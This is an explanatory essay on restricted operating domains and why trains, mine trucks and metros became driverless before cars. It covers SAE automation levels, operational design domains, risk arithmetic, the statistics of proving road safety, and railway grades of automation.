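# Restricted Operating Domains and Early Autonomy: Why Trains, Mines and Aircraft Were Automated Before Cars

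## What a restricted operating domain is and what is claimed for it

A driverless metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, and driverless haul trucks began operating at a copper mine in Chile in 2008. The public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, when Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) noted that this came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed.

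Cars were automated last, which is odd commercially because the world has far more cars than metro trains or mine trucks, so automating them offered the largest reward. The usual explanation is that trains and mine trucks work in restricted settings, where nature or the operator's rules limit access, routes or conditions, so a machine meets fewer kinds of situation. A metro train runs on its own track and a mine truck on private ground, while a car shares the street with other road users. Testing this explanation requires a definition of "restricted", and the most exact definitions come from the engineers who write standards for road vehicles.

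### Automation, driverless operation and the operational design domain

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard commonly known as J3016. SAE, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, issued the standard in 2014 and revised it in 2021 with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

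SAE adopts the dictionary definition of automation, which is the use of devices to replace human labour. Driving automation is narrower and requires hardware and software to do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job. Conventional cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car. Driving here includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or departure time.

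A vehicle is driverless when it operates with no one on board or beside it who is ready to take over, though it may carry passengers. Under SAE's similar definition, an empty vehicle still counts as driverless if it relies on a person elsewhere to take over by radio link. The term describes where the people are, so it doesn't indicate how much of the driving the machine does.

Every automated system also has conditions for which its maker built it. SAE calls these the operational design domain (ODD), the "operating conditions under which" a system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". They can include place, time of day, weather, road type and the presence or absence of certain traffic. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, keeps the phrase "designed to function", but its introduction goes further and describes the ODD as the set of conditions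 in which a system can do the driving "safely during a trip". These definitions differ because a system may not drive safely in all the conditions it was designed for.

ISO sorts the conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic, and the vehicle's own movement). One of SAE's examples is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and along one prescribed route. SAE leaves rain and speed open. With figures that ISO uses elsewhere as illustrations, the truck's ODD could read like this:

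| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scenery | The port, inside a mapped boundary, and the named roads of one 30-mile route |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; no rain, or light rain below 2.5 mm an hour |
| Dynamic elements | Up to 70 km/h when dry and 40 km/h in rain; whatever traffic the port and the route carry |

A truck is within its ODD only when every listed condition is met. If it is on a permitted road at a permitted hour but the rain exceeds the limit, it has left its ODD. Under ISO's rules, a maker who names a zone includes everything in it that the maker does not expressly exclude, so the ODD for a truck that cannot cope with fog must exclude fog.

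In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins traces the limits of an ODD to two kinds of weakness. The system may fail to perceive its surroundings well enough, as when low sun blinds a camera, or it may fail to act reliably, as when ice lengthens the stopping distance. If the maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, Hawkins advises considering tighter limits. SAE notes in a footnote that makers may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue or their appetite for risk. A narrow ODD is therefore imperfect evidence that the vehicle could not operate more widely.

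ISO also separates the ODD, which describes the vehicle, from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions of the place where the vehicle is to work. Either can be restricted. The builders of a driverless metro change the place by fencing off or burying the track until it holds very little that the train cannot handle. The operator of a robot taxi mostly leaves the city as it is and restricts when and where the taxi drives, with limits on weather or speed and a geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the vehicle will not operate driverless. Streets inside the geofence still produce situations outside the ODD, so the taxi needs some way to detect them and stop. People call both arrangements a "limited domain", but the success of driverless metros is weaker evidence about robot taxis than the shared name suggests.

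SAE's terms, set out in J3016, apply to vehicles on roads open to the public and exclude those that run only on rails. Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation. Applying the term ODD to a metro, a mine truck or an airliner therefore stretches it, but this seems harmless. SAE's own committee comes close to doing the same when it cites airport people movers to explain what an ODD does.

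### The SAE levels, and why Level 4 needs an ODD

J3016 is best known for its six levels. They record who does what while the system is switched on.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds when the system cannot continue | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person, with help on either steering or speed | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; person watches the road and supervises | Person | Limited |
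| 3 | System | Person, when the system issues a request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | Unlimited |

Even at Level 5, SAE requires a system to drive only where a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, so it may wait out a white-out snowstorm.

The levels describe how the work is divided between person and machine. The conditions under which the machine does its share are a separate matter, but SAE's committee acknowledges that it combined the two into one number for simplicity. It therefore asks anyone describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to give both a level and an ODD. *Narrow frame provides safety*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a self-parking feature that is Level 4 on a geofenced campus. The Level 4 claim applies only there, and the same car may have no automation on the road outside.

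Unless the ODD is specified, "Level 4" can describe very different vehicles. SAE notes that vehicles meeting the definition have carried passengers around airports for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2021) sets requirements for Level 4 vehicles that run slowly along predefined routes. Waymo taxis in city traffic are also Level 4, as Božović (2026) explains in the Engadget article *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. A higher level does not necessarily mean a harder technical problem. In SAE's comparison, a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder technically than the Level 4 airport shuttle. The committee warns that the level numbers do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, or imply an order of deployment.

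Readers still tend to see the SAE levels as a progression. Templeton, in *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful* (2016), complained that numbering the levels suggests a progression that is "almost certainly wrong". He proposed dropping the levels and classifying vehicles by the roads and conditions they can handle unsupervised. He had a point that these are more informative than a level number, but his claim that Level 2 would end up a footnote was a forecast and needs testing.

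Makers assign the levels of their own systems. SAE says no set of tests can conclusively establish a level, so it records what the designers intended, and a system that performs badly keeps its level. This makes "first Level 4 vehicle" a poor milestone in the history of automation. A much better one is "first service with nobody on board ready to take over, in these stated conditions".

### Stopping safely, and the people who help

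A Level 4 system, unlike a Level 3 system, must be able to handle problems without a person. It has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" for use when a trip cannot or should not continue. A fault or leaving the ODD can trigger this. In one of SAE's examples, a city-centre vehicle develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the lane can also qualify, depending on the fault and the surroundings. If a failure disables the driving system itself, the vehicle may have a cruder function that halts it where it is, but SAE does not count that as reaching a minimal risk condition.

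The system must also detect when it is about to leave its ODD. ISO describes this as continuously checking current conditions against the written limits, with enough warning to act. The limits can allow brief lapses. A maker might permit two minutes of heavy rain. In SAE's example, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines keeps operating through a short stretch of faded paint, but prompts the person on board to take over if the lines disappear for longer.

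People remain involved in three quite different ways, and loose reporting often runs them together.

- A **safety driver** sits in a test vehicle, watches it drive and takes over if necessary. The vehicle is not driverless, but under SAE's rules it keeps the level its designers intend for the finished product. A company can therefore truthfully report Level 4 cars on public roads years before any of them runs empty.
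- **Remote assistance** is advice from a person at a distance while the system goes on doing all the driving. SAE's example is a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane; an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.
- **Remote driving** means that a person at a distance steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE is blunt that this "is not driving automation". The driver has moved to another room.

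Remote assistance and remote driving can occur in the same fleet. For example, a remote driver may return a Level 4 delivery vehicle to its depot after it has parked itself because of a fault. Classification depends on who responds when something goes wrong. A vehicle with remote assistance must still reach a minimal risk condition if nobody answers. If it needs a remote person to get it there, it is at most Level 3 under SAE's definitions.

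### The two claims

The first claim is the domain explanation: restricted settings went first because the restriction made the machine's task easier. It has three premises.

1. The settings that machines took over early were more restricted than public roads.
2. Restriction makes the machine's task easier.
3. That ease is why those settings came first.

The first premise becomes circular if a setting is called simple because it was automated. ISO's list of conditions helps avoid this, since one can compare the junctions, weather and traffic of a metro tunnel and a city street without considering which was automated first. SAE supports the second premise, judging that the enclosed course of a people mover makes Level 4 "technologically less challenging". Few engineers would disagree, but this is a judgement, and the size of the effect is not yet known.

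The third premise is the most open to attack, because the other two could be true even if something else determined when each vehicle was automated. A metro or a mine has a single operator who owns the ground and pays the drivers, whereas most motorists drive themselves for nothing. Permit rules also differ. California's Department of Motor Vehicles first allowed driverless testing and deployment on the state's roads on 2 April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but a mine truck on private ground needs no such permit. Restriction alone also cannot be sufficient, since most trains still carry drivers and airliners still carry pilots, in settings far more orderly than a street.

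The second claim, the staged path, is a prediction that cars will become driverless in limited domains first and that their makers will then widen those domains. It does not follow from the domain explanation. Easy settings may have been automated first because they were easy, but cars could still start in a few districts and stay there if each new city or climate takes as much work as the last. People movers, for example, have run for decades on enclosed courses without becoming vehicles for open roads. Cars might also skip the limited stage if driver assistance that already works on most roads became good enough to do without the driver. Templeton thought this unlikely because such systems often have no path to the reliability an empty car needs.

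The prediction could also come true for reasons that have little to do with technical ease, because regulators can impose stages. California requires companies to test with safety drivers before they test without them. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that truck developers need a million miles before deployment and may count up to 400,000 from elsewhere, but only if the ODD there was comparable. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the state can also limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast or in what weather it drives, when public safety requires it. The California DMV has a separate application for companies that want to change their operating limits after deployment. A car service that grows district by district under such rules would fit the staged path even if its engineers had been ready for the whole state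 on the first day. ISO also expects makers to revise an ODD repeatedly, whether to expand or shrink it, so a fair test of the staged path has to count withdrawals as well as expansions.

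## How a restricted setting makes a machine's task easier

The domain explanation assumes that restriction makes a machine's task easier. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, set out the reasoning in a 1960 essay on whether machines would come to manage companies. In his view, people can get a machine to work in a complicated and changing world either by making it flexible enough to cope or by simplifying the world around it.

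Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, applies Simon's choice to the crossing of North America. The first western explorers, like the Native Americans before them, walked and climbed, because human legs adapt to almost any ground. A steam locomotive carries far more, far faster, but can't cross rough ground, so the railway companies prepared the ground by laying track. Langlois adds that this became worthwhile only once the population had started to move west.

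Laying a mile of track costs much the same whether one train a day uses it or fifty. A flexible machine is expensive to develop, but each further copy is cheap and can be used wherever the machine can handle the conditions. Adapting the environment therefore makes most sense where many journeys follow few routes, as on a metro line. Cars travel between millions of addresses, and nobody could afford to build a fenced-off track to each one. Langlois expects rigid machines in prepared surroundings to remain common for such economic reasons, whatever becomes technically possible.

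### Environmental control and enveloping

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, calls this preparation of the surroundings environmental control. He starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Drivers cannot write down all the rules they follow, so programmers cannot copy those rules into a machine. Machine learning gets around this problem by inferring the rules from examples, while environmental control removes the situations in which the machine would need them.

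Autor's clearest example is the car windscreen. Robots fit windscreens on the assembly line, but technicians replace broken ones, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame takes more adaptability than any robot had in 2014. Although the part and the car are the same in both jobs, every car in the factory arrives in the same position and condition, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the setting.

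Redesigning a warehouse can allow fairly simple robots to work in it. Kiva Systems, a company that Amazon bought in 2012, arranged goods on uniform freestanding racks. Its robots drive under a rack, lift it slightly and carry it across a level floor to a worker, who picks out the item that a laser pointer marks. Kiva's engineers split the old job of walking the shelves, leaving all the awkward handling of merchandise to people and giving the robots only the routine carrying.

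Autor also counts ordinary roads as an environment adapted for machines. Cars need a smooth surface, and he cites an estimate that roads, car parks and other sealed ground cover 43,000 square miles of the 48 contiguous US states, roughly the area of Ohio. Driverless cars therefore benefit greatly from the work of earlier generations, who rebuilt the ground for wheels. However, those generations designed the signs, signals and road markings for human eyes, and they left the roads open to everybody.

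Autor's last example is Google's experimental self-driving car, the forerunner of Waymo's. It compared what its sensors detected with detailed maps that engineers had prepared by hand. If the street differed from the map, for instance because a police officer was directing traffic where the map showed a working signal, the car asked its human operator to take over. Autor compared it to "a train running on invisible tracks". The comparison fits less well now, because Waymo's driverless taxis evidently handle many surprises that a train could not steer around, but they still keep to a mapped area.

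The philosopher Luciano Floridi reached a similar idea from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is a closed box in which water jets can clean plates without being able to recognise them. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, argues that people have been "enveloping" the wider world for decades, and that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings had come to suit machines of limited ability. This argument fits a metro better than a robot taxi, whose operator rebuilds very little. However, Floridi includes digital information in the surroundings, so a detailed street map would count. He also warns that people may end up adjusting to the machines because the machines will not work otherwise.

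Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, proposes enveloping as a safety measure. Robbins argues that when nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions, society should confine it to a small physical or virtual environment where it can do its job without harming people. To set that boundary, Robbins argues, people must first know the system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and limits.

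### Choosing a place, rebuilding it and keeping people out

An operator can choose an easy place for a machine to work, rebuild a place, or keep people out of it. Discussions of restricted settings often conflate these actions, but they cost different amounts and solve different problems, so it matters which of them a given success relied on.

A company that chooses an easy setting doesn't have to change it. A robot taxi company that starts on wide, dry suburban streets can begin as soon as its cars are ready, because it has nothing to build there. The cars still meet everything that normally uses those streets, but in smaller numbers or better weather. The Google car's maps are closer to choosing a setting than to rebuilding one, because they give the software more information without changing the street, although Autor groups them with Kiva's racks.

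Rebuilding a place reduces the abilities a machine needs to work there. Railway track removes the need to steer, and Kiva's racks remove the need to recognise and grip thousands of different products. The cost grows with the size of the place, and whoever rebuilds it must own the ground or have the owner's consent.

The owner of private land may need only a locked gate to keep people out, but a city does not really have the right to exclude people from an ordinary street, which exists to let them in. Exclusion can also be partial. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a research programme on automated road transport at Berkeley, described several such arrangements in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (2016). One is a slow shuttle in a pedestrian zone or on a campus, where the rules keep out fast vehicles but allow pedestrians. Another is a lane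 reserved for buses or trucks.

Real settings usually combine choosing where a machine operates, excluding other traffic, and installing equipment to help it. Shladover's driverless parking garage excludes pedestrians and human-driven cars, and has sensors that inform each arriving car which spaces are free. Driverless metros use all three methods, so their safety record is weak evidence of how well choosing the setting works on its own, which is the method robot taxi companies mostly rely on.

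A chart in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* shows the general trade-off between the degree of automation and the openness of the setting. Driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages are at one end, with high automation in very closed settings. Driving on public roads with people supervising is at the other. Robot taxis no longer fit that end of the chart, since they drive on open streets without a driver, though only in chosen places. The chart also has a single axis for openness, so it doesn't separate a dry open street from a fenced wet one.

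### What the machine gains

A restriction can make the task easier in at least four ways.

Most obviously, a machine in a restricted setting meets fewer kinds of object. Software that must tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, a dog or a blowing bag needs good sensors and many examples. On a closed track, it may only need to detect that something is there. Fraunhofer's article adds that this helps machine learning as well as older kinds of programming. Learned software depends on data that represent its surroundings, and engineers can collect such data much more easily for a narrow setting than for a wide one. Restricting the setting and using machine learning are therefore less opposed than Autor's two routes suggest.

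A restricted setting also makes behaviour more predictable. Recognising a car at a junction is easier than predicting whether it will wait. On a private site, the operator can fix the routes, set the rules of priority and dismiss drivers who ignore them. Public roads have rules too, but people break them daily, and a driverless car has to handle this safely.

The time a machine has to decide depends more on spacing and speed than on the number of objects around it. Shladover points out that an aircraft autopilot rarely has to deal with more than one or two other aircraft, which are far enough away to leave tens of seconds for a decision. A car has to track dozens of vehicles and obstacles and respond within fractions of a second. He considered a software delay of even a tenth of a second likely to be hazardous in traffic.

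A speed limit gives ground vehicles some of this time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road. At 50 km/h, the vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. At 20 km/h, with the same sensors and software, it needs about 5 metres. If it did hit someone at 20 km/h, it would have less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

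Finally, a restricted setting can let a machine stop safely whenever it is unsure, so it doesn't need to understand everything it meets. Shladover gives the example of a slow shuttle that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, which annoys the passengers but hurts nobody. On a motorway, an unnecessary hard stop can cause a crash, so the software must almost never miss a real hazard and must also very rarely raise a false alarm. These requirements conflict because a more cautious detector raises more false alarms. Shladover suggested "safe harbor" areas along automated motorways where a car in trouble could stop, an option that aircraft in flight don't have.

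Restricting the setting does not remove every surprise. Langlois compares a factory line to a railway because both run fast by eliminating variation and are vulnerable to whatever variation remains. If a round peg arrives where the line needs a square one, the whole line may halt. Companies therefore surround rigid machines with people such as maintenance crews, inspectors and schedulers, who handle the exceptions. Langlois calls these people buffers and holds that uncertainty can at best move "up the hierarchy" to more adaptable humans. Kiva's pickers and the remote assistants of a robot taxi fleet fill this role. Driverless systems rarely run without staff, so a fair account of what a restriction achieves has to include these people.

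### A simple sum for risk

These gains fit into one formula. List the situations that a machine can meet, and for each one multiply how often it occurs, how likely the machine is to handle it badly, and how much harm follows when it does. The total is the risk:

risk = Σ (frequency of a situation × chance of failure × harm)

The table applies this to an imaginary vehicle, first on a city street and then on a fenced route with no human drivers. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Frequencies are per million hours of driving, and a harm of 1 equals one minor injury.

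| Situation | Frequency on the street | Chance of failure | Harm | Risk on the street | Risk on the fenced route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object lies in the lane | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human driver turns across its path | 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
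| Something the designers did not foresee | 100 | 1 in 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **69** | **4** |

The fence reduces two terms to zero and, assuming it makes surprises one-tenth as common, cuts the last term from 10 to 1. The risk falls by 94% without any improvement to the machine.

Other restrictions reduce other parts of the sum. Choosing a quiet suburb might cut pedestrian encounters from 50,000 to 5,000, which would lower the pedestrian term from 50 to 5. A low speed limit doesn't change the number of encounters, but it reduces the chance of failure in each one and the harm a failure causes. If it cut the chance of failure to 1 in 50,000 and the harm to 4, the pedestrian term would fall from 50 to 4.

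The zeros in the table may be too low. Suppose the engineers rely on the fence and leave out pedestrian detection, so that the vehicle hits half the people who get onto the route. Ten intruders per million hours would then produce a risk of 10 × 1/2 × 10 = 50, the same as on the open street, even though the fence keeps out 99.98% of pedestrians. Engineers may put detectors on a closed route for this reason, and a builder who removes a situation still has to ask how reliably it stays removed.

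Safety engineers call some settings open contexts, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) defines as settings that designers cannot fully specify in advance because they are too complex or unpredictable, or because they change over time. Public roads meet all of these conditions. Designers can come much closer to listing everything that might happen in a tunnel. This may be the greatest advantage of a closed setting, since engineers cannot test a machine's response to a situation they haven't listed.

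### How many hours it takes to prove safety

Even if a machine drives safely, proving it is hard because human drivers seldom crash. Shladover calculated from US traffic statistics for 2011 that there was one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours of driving and one injury crash for every 64,000 hours.

If failures of a given kind occur independently at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, the probability that a test fleet drives T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show that the failure rate is below λ with the usual 95% confidence, the fleet must drive without a failure until this probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ, which is about three times the average interval between failures at rate λ.

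By Shladover's figures, matching human drivers on fatal crashes takes about 9.9 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles running 20 hours a day would need about thirteen and a half years to drive that many. For injury crashes, the same fleet could drive the required 192,000 hours in 96 days.

The test takes thirteen and a half years only if no fatal crash occurs. If one does, the same method requires about 4.7/λ hours in total instead of 3/λ, and the test lasts more than 21 years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates how many more fatality-free miles a company must drive after a death to support its original claim. The calculation also includes prior confidence that the engineers have met their design goal, so the result depends on how much confidence a regulator accepts.

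Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out the argument in full in *Driving to Safety*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They counted miles instead of hours and used US figures for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Besides the failure-free case, they asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is safer than human drivers if its true rate is 20% lower than theirs.

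| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate below the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

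A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their vehicles, and called for other methods, such as simulation, tests of set scenarios and pilot studies.

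They considered even these figures optimistic. The human benchmark is uncertain because many injuries and crashes go unreported. It also changes over time, and US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a fleet took twelve years to match the old figure, human drivers might have improved in the meantime.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) rejects accumulated mileage altogether as a way to validate a vehicle and proposes a formal model of safe driving instead. It assumes that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, about three times Shladover's rate, which puts the minimum test distance at 30 million miles. The gap between 30 million and 275 million miles comes from different assumed human accident rates and different standards of proof. No test programme in 2017 could have driven either distance.

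Evidence about less serious crashes arrives much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that fewer miles are needed because minor events are far more frequent than severe ones, and because a large difference between machine and human shows up faster than a small one. Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest classes of event. Kalra and Paddock's formula also implies that larger differences take fewer miles to detect. Showing that a vehicle has half the human injury rate would take roughly 16 million miles, compared with 161 million for a vehicle that is 20% better.

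The reply has held up well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises published comparisons that found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries than human benchmarks after 7.1 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study that found a clear difference in crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo has since reached 271 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026), almost the distance RAND gave as the minimum for evidence on deaths. But the fleet drove nearly all of those miles after the service opened to the public, so Kalra and Paddock were right that no company would prove before release that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers.

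A low rate of minor crashes may not mean a low rate of deaths. Among human drivers the ratio of minor crashes to deaths is fairly stable, but a machine may fail differently. A Waymo paper recorded no actual or simulated event in which a car left the road, struck a fixed object or rolled over. Such single-vehicle crashes account for 27% of US road deaths. If that record held, robot taxis could reduce deaths by more than they reduce minor crashes. But a rare fault that appears only at high speed would raise deaths relative to minor crashes, and data on minor collisions over millions of miles might not reveal it.

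### What a restriction changes in the proof

The number of failure-free hours required, 3/λ, does not depend on how many situations a vehicle might meet. To show a rate below one fatal crash in 3.3 million hours, a vehicle on a single fenced route needs the same 9.9 million hours as a vehicle on every road in the country. The restriction does make the vehicle far more likely to complete those hours without a failure.

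Restricting where a vehicle drives can even increase the test mileage needed to show that it is safe, because it should be compared with people driving in the same conditions. Kalra and Paddock calculated their mileages for vehicles able to drive anywhere, and note that vehicles with a limited domain need a different human benchmark. That benchmark is harder to beat where human drivers already do well. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports an earlier calculation by Smith, in which an automated car needed 725,000 crash-free miles to show with 99% confidence that it crashed less often than human drivers, counting crashes of all kinds. An automated heavy truck needed 2.6 million, because trained professionals drive today's trucks and cover much of their distance on relatively safe freeways. For fatal crashes, the truck needed fewer miles than the car, 241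 million against 300 million.

A restriction can make some of the statistics unnecessary. If a speed limit all but rules out deaths, the owner can reasonably concentrate on injuries, and the requirement falls from 9.9 million hours to 192,000. If a barrier keeps pedestrians out, the owner needs evidence that the barrier works, which an inspector can check in an afternoon. A closed setting also lets engineers list the possible situations and test the machine on each, instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) argue that a well-defined operational design domain cuts off the "long tail" of increasingly improbable situations, and they expect it to substantially reduce the physical testing needed.

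That expectation holds only if, as Skoglund and colleagues state, the situations left out are improbable enough to pose no unreasonable risk. On a fenced route, the builder can enforce this condition. An operator that has only chosen its streets has to estimate how often the omitted situations occur, and for the rarest and worst of them, the estimate needs the same long mileage that the ODD was meant to save. The three kinds of restriction therefore differ more in how hard it is to prove safety than in how safely the machine performs. Choosing easy streets may greatly reduce a robot taxi's crash rate, but its operator may still need almost as much statistical evidence to show that it is safe.

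The evidence also applies only to the domain that produced it. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers an insurer pricing cover for a robot taxi service in a new city. Jang argues that the new city's risk isn't just another sample from the old cities' risk, because junctions, weather and pedestrian numbers differ. Software trained mainly in Phoenix, for example, might do worse in San Francisco's denser grid. Each software release also changes what the insurer is covering, so some of the record comes from software no longer in use.

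Jang tested this on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. The method gives each city a weight from 0, where the insurer should use the average of all the cities, to 1, where it can rely entirely on the city's own record. The weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46, so estimates for even a city with a substantial record still relied on the other cities' records. Combining the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately, which shows that experience partly carries over. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to a favourable overall result.

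How much evidence carries over from one place to another presumably depends on how similar the places are, and distance is a poor guide to similarity. Jang notes that downtown Phoenix's street grid and pedestrian patterns have more in common with downtown Austin's than with those of Phoenix's own suburbs. A company expanding its operating area could in principle use a measure of similarity between cities to estimate how much of its evidence still applies. With only four cities, Jang could not show that such a measure improves the estimates, but calculates that the improvement would become detectable with about twelve.

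## Trains: separated track and who still drives

Comparing railways with one another tests the domain explanation better than comparing metros with city streets, because trains share most of their technology. All trains follow rails and signals and brake slowly, but some run in sealed tunnels while others pass unfenced fields and cross public roads. If restriction determines which machines lose their drivers, the most enclosed lines should have become driverless first.

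### How an automatic train runs

Rails steer a train, so its automation only has to control speed. But a train can't swerve, and its steel wheels grip the rails poorly. A passenger train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, a tenth of the rate of a car braking firmly, needs about 1.4 km to stop from 160 km/h. The driver can rarely see that far, so the railway has to make sure the line ahead is clear of other trains before the train gets there.

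Automation builds on that signalling. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024), in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, describe the main systems, which on a modern metro work in roughly this order:

1. The interlocking, equipment that sets the points and prevents conflicting routes, reserves a stretch of track for one train. The signalling then sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point.
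2. Automatic train protection (ATP) calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop within its authority, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it.
3. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates, holds speed and brakes, always below the ATP limit.
4. Near a station, beacons on the track correct the train's estimate of its position, so that ATO can stop it with its doors opposite the platform doors.
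5. Both sets of doors open and close, and the train cannot leave until the equipment confirms that they have shut. Automatic train supervision (ATS) compares the train's progress with the timetable and decides when it departs.

ATP limits a train's speed to √(2ad), the highest speed from which it can stop within its remaining d metres of authority when braking at a rate a. For a metro train braking at 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 72 km/h with 200 metres left and 36 km/h with 50 metres left. If the ATO software fails and commands a higher speed, ATP still stops the train. Engineers can therefore put most of their effort into proving that ATP, the simpler system, is safe.

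Nothing in this sequence monitors the track ahead. The signalling sends the train information about where other trains are and how far it may go, whereas a car has to work these things out from its own sensors. But the signalling would not detect a person on the rails, so metro builders keep people off the track with tunnels, fences, viaducts and doors along the platform edge.

### The grades of automation

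Rail engineers classify lines by grade of automation (GoA), based on which tasks staff still perform. The table uses the definitions in Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon and in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

| Grade | Keeping trains apart | Driving and braking | Watching the track | Doors and emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
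| GoA2 | System | System | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | System | Staff on board |
| GoA4 | System | System | System | System, with a control room |

The standard's name for GoA3 is "driverless train operation", but a GoA3 train carries a staff member who takes over after a fault. Under the definition used earlier for road vehicles, only GoA4 is driverless.

The grades of automation resemble the SAE levels, and a GoA2 driver is similar to the supervising driver of a Level 2 car. However, the international standards define the grades for urban lines whose track is separate from other traffic, so the restricted setting is part of the definition. The grade does not show that a metro can satisfy the requirement to watch the track with a barrier, while a main-line train at the same grade would need to recognise a fallen tree.

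German researchers have therefore drawn up a longer list of what a main-line driver does. It includes shunting, checking signals and overhead wires, noticing damage to trains on the next track, talking to the dispatcher, diagnosing faults and preparing the train for service. Their proposal leaves open who would do three of the tasks at GoA4. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon adapt the road-vehicle ODD to railways and add a group of conditions for operational duties that cars don't have.

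### From one person in the cab to none

The oldest driverless railways carried no passengers. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) dates driverless metros to the 1920s, which makes sense only if it counts lines such as London's Post Office Railway. From 1927, that railway moved mail in small trains through its own tunnel, where nobody could wander onto the track and a crash would mostly have damaged the mail.

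London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with passenger trains that drove themselves between stations, a level of automation called GoA2. An operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start the train. The trains still needed someone on board to look after the doors, the track and anything that went wrong, but not to control their speed.

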